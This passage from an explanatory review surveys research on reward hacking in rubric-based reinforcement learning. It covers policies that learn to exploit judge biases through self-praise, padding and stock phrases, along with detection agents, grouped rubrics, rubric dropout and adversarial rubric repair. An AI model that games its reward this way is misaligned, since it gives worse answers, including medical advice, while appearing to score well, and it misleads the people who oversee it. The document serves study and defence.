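Ordinary judges have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a test environment called CHERRL, in which they choose the bias. One judge scores the answer against its rubric, and a second adds a bonus of 0.5 if the answer has a particular feature. The features were specific words, a specific layout, phrases of blessing and praise of the answer itself. The researchers recorded the two parts of the reward separately, so they could see when the policy began to exploit the bonus.

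They trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on two datasets, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for medicine. Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs, but it began at very different points. The researchers suspect that the feature in the other two runs was too rare for the policy to discover before training ended.

The table also gives an odds ratio, which measures how the feature was related to success at the task early in training. A value above 1 means that successful answers were more likely to have the feature than unsuccessful ones. The final column gives scores on a test of the same skill. Training without a bonus reached 33.3 for instructions and 47.4 for medicine.

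| Data | Feature that earned the bonus | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began | Test score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Specific words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Layout | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |
| Medicine | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
| Medicine | Specific words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
| Medicine | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |

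Features that often accompanied good answers generally led to hacking sooner. This is probably because training reinforces these features along with the good answers, so the policy soon writes them more often and receives the bonus. Self-praise did the most damage but took more than 450 steps to emerge, so a short trial run would have missed it.

Six runs are too few to establish the exact relation, and the bonuses are cruder than a real judge's biases. But every hacked policy scored worse than its counterpart trained without a bonus, so one consistent bias can be enough to make a policy worse. Scores on Arena-Hard, a general test that uses a model as judge, often changed little. One of the policies that learned to praise itself scored higher there than its counterpart, possibly because its habits suited that test's judge.

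Wang and colleagues also built an agent that searches training logs for the start of hacking without access to the separate bonus. It compares early and late answers, forms a hypothesis about a shortcut and then narrows down when the shortcut spread. The best version's estimate of the start was off by an average of 20 steps across the six runs. Two simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed the hacking in three of the runs. All six runs contained hacking, so the test doesn't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm on a normal run.

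### Making criteria count together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* argues that the weighted sum itself causes much of the damage, because a policy can make up for a missed decision by collecting minor points. It proposes protocol-level rubrics, which sort the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a task. In an urgent medical case, these might be ruling out dangerous conditions, examining the patient and deciding where to send them. A group earns its combined weight only if the answer meets every criterion in it. Each group also has a failure clause, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels its credit.

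In the example of the sick baby, suppose a developer puts the vital criterion and three of the minor ones in one group, worth 8, and the other four minor ones in another, worth 4. An answer that meets only the seven minor criteria now scores 4/12, or 0.33, instead of 0.58. An answer that completes only the first group scores 8/12, or 0.67. But an answer that only sends the parent to hospital scores zero, because it completes neither group. Since the method rewards only completed groups, it works only if the criteria in each group belong together.

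The study tested the method by training Qwen3-4B with three random seeds. It measured coverage, meaning how well answers met HealthBench's criteria for each case, and appropriateness, meaning how well they met separate physician-written criteria not used in training. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged both.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
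| Weighted sum, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups, wording unchanged | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Protocol-level rubrics | 36.8 | 35.0 |

The policy trained on the weighted sum lost more than half its appropriateness, mostly in the first 50 steps. Given the prompt "My baby has a fever", it wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both physician criteria for the case, one of which requires that the referral not be buried in a long answer. The policy trained on protocol-level rubrics wrote about 5,300 characters and met both criteria.

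Neither shorter answers nor a KL penalty solved the problem. The penalty restored appropriateness only when it was strong enough to stop most of the learning. Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the loss, which is good evidence that how a rubric combines its criteria matters, as well as their content. Having the judge give one score for the whole list worked about as well as the new method in medicine, but not in science.

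Even the best of these rewards left the policy's advice much less appropriate than the untrained model's. The reward still adds up the groups' scores, so the policy can still gain by writing more. Missing criteria, the explanation Mahmoud and colleagues give, may account for part of the remaining loss. By contrast, supervised fine-tuning on example answers from the same rubric dataset raised appropriateness to 66.3, though it also lowered scores on a difficult science test by 5 points at this size and by 12 points with an 8-billion-parameter model. Still, a developer with good example answers shouldn't assume that reinforcement learning on a rubric will improve on them.

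The study also describes a test that takes little compute and can find a rubric's weaknesses before training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and rescored them. Under the weighted sum, naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless rewording changed it. A developer could use these numbers to predict what the policy would learn.

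### Changing or attacking the rubric

Another remedy, *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), keeps the weighted sum but removes a random 30% to 50% of the criteria from it at every training step. All the answers in a GRPO group are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. A stock phrase that satisfies one general criterion, such as "well organised", is then rewarded only some of the time.

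Dropping a fraction f of the criteria shrinks every answer's lead over its group by the same fraction on average, and GRPO cancels this effect when it divides by the standard deviation. The dropping still adds noise, especially when a lead depends on one heavily weighted criterion. Suppose two answers are each 4 points ahead of the group average, one because of a single criterion and the other because of four criteria worth a point each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both leads average 2 points, but their standard deviations are 2 and 1. Training therefore reinforces broad improvements more steadily than narrow ones. The drawback is that this rule treats a vital decision with a large weight the same way as a shortcut.

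The researchers trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and measured quality with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs 20 times as much. They scored the models' answers to medical and science questions from outside the training data. The table gives the stronger judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Criteria dropped | Medicine, best score | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, best score | Science, steps 400–600 |
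|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Without dropout, the scores followed the pattern Gao and colleagues found for scalar reward models. In medicine, both judges' scores rose until about step 240, after which Claude's fell while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. In science, Claude's score fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600, compared with 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped.

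Dropout reduces over-optimisation but does not prevent it. The best scores with and without dropout were nearly the same in medicine, and dropout's were only slightly better in science, so a developer who could stop training at the right moment would gain little from it. Stopping the ordinary science run at its peak would give a much better result than training with dropout for 600 steps. The evidence comes from one run per setting. In medicine, dropping 60% of the criteria gave slightly worse results than dropping none.

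Repeated criteria weaken the method. If two criteria test the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, both are dropped only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together, which gave better results at every model size. Giving more weight to the criteria that best distinguished between answers gave worse results. In medicine, this weighting ended up below ordinary training, perhaps because it concentrated the reward on the criteria that the policy was learning to exploit.

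A developer can also repair the rubric before training, much as Ray tested programmatic checkers for bugs. In *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a language model tries to write a bad answer that gets full marks. If a separate judge confirms the defect, another model revises the rubric to catch it, and the process repeats for up to seven rounds. One automatically written rubric checked only whether an answer named Paris as the capital of France, so it passed an answer that also placed Paris in Asia. The repaired rubric included the missing check.

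The resulting rubrics scored the preferred answer above the rejected one 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt. As with scalar reward models, this accuracy only weakly predicts how well training will work. The training results are more useful evidence, and policies trained on the repaired rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons across three models. The repairs can fix only the defects that the attacking model finds and the judge recognises, so a policy optimised for a long time may still find others.

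### Merging specialists passes their rewards on

In a modern training recipe, the policy trained against a judge may not be the model the developer releases. DeepSeek trained separate specialists for mathematics, coding, instruction following and other areas, each with supervised fine-tuning and then GRPO. It then merged more than ten of them into one model by on-policy distillation, which replaced the mixed reinforcement learning stage of its previous recipe. Lambert and Timbers found the same general approach at several developers in 2026.

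In on-policy distillation, the new model (the student) writes an answer, and a specialist (the teacher) assigns probabilities to every possible next token at each point in it. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. DeepSeek minimises

loss = sum over teachers i of wᵢ · KL(student ‖ teacher i)

where wᵢ is the weight of each teacher. The mathematics specialist guides answers to mathematics problems, the coding specialist guides programs, and so on. Reinforcement learning gives a whole answer one number, but this method gives the student detailed guidance at every token. Because the student practises on its own answers, it also learns what to do after its own mistakes. DeepSeek reports that the method avoids the loss of performance that often comes from averaging models' parameters or mixing many rewards in one run.

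This final stage involves no judge, but it doesn't escape the judges' errors. Suppose a teacher is the ideal policy for some reward r under a KL penalty, as in RLHF. Substituting the formula for that policy into the student's loss gives

β · KL(student ‖ teacher) = β · KL(student ‖ reference) − average r + a constant

Because the constant depends only on the prompts, training the student to match the teacher is equivalent to training it on the teacher's reward with the teacher's KL penalty. Real teachers only approximate the ideal policy, and students only approximate their teachers, but the student still learns the behaviour that the reward reinforced. If a writing specialist praises its own work in 80% of its answers because its judge rewarded self-praise, a student that matches it will do the same on writing tasks.

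Separate specialists have one advantage for safety. A developer can test each one before merging them and retrain any that has learned bad behaviour, without having to work out which of a dozen mixed rewards caused it.

### What published recipes show

Looking at what supplied the training signal for specific models makes it easier to assess whether judges and programs have replaced reward models.

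| Model | Tasks a program can check | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | No separate reward | Scalar reward model trained on human comparisons |
| Llama 3 (2024) | No reinforcement learning in the final recipe | Scalar reward model to select examples, then DPO |
| Tülu 3 (2024) | Answer matching and checks of explicit instructions | DPO |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | Answer matching, test cases and format rules | Scalar reward models for helpfulness and safety |
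| DeepSeek-V4 (2026) | Rules and test cases | The policy as a generative judge with rubrics |

By 2025, these recipes had clearly switched to programs for scoring checkable tasks. The change in open-ended tasks is more recent and less complete. DeepSeek, a leading developer, used scalar reward models in R1 and replaced them in V4, but it still relies on learned judgement, and the V4 report still refers in general terms to "reward models tailored to specific success criteria". The report doesn't compare the new judge with a scalar reward model on the same tasks, so we can't tell from V4's strong benchmark results which is better.

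All but the first of these models have openly available parameters, and their developers describe their training in more detail than most. The largest closed developers may use different methods, and they have published only patchy information about their rewards.

OpenAI named some of its reward signals in its account of the GPT-4o update, but it didn't publish their weights or explain exactly how the main one worked. It also tests its models on rubrics, including HealthBench, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* notes that OpenAI's newer evaluations on that benchmark penalise long answers. These tests don't show whether OpenAI trains its models on similar rewards.

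Anthropic has published Constitutional AI, Sharma and colleagues' tests of the Claude 2 preference model, and MacDiarmid and colleagues' study of reward hacking in its production training environments. Anthropic does not explain in these publications how it combines such rewards to train its current models.

A 2024 survey by Wang, Ramnath and colleagues lists Google's Gemini among the systems developed with RLHF. The survey predates the widespread use of rubric rewards and doesn't show how much of Gemini's training depended on a scalar reward model. DeepSeek's decision to drop such models is therefore not evidence that Google, OpenAI or Anthropic has done the same.
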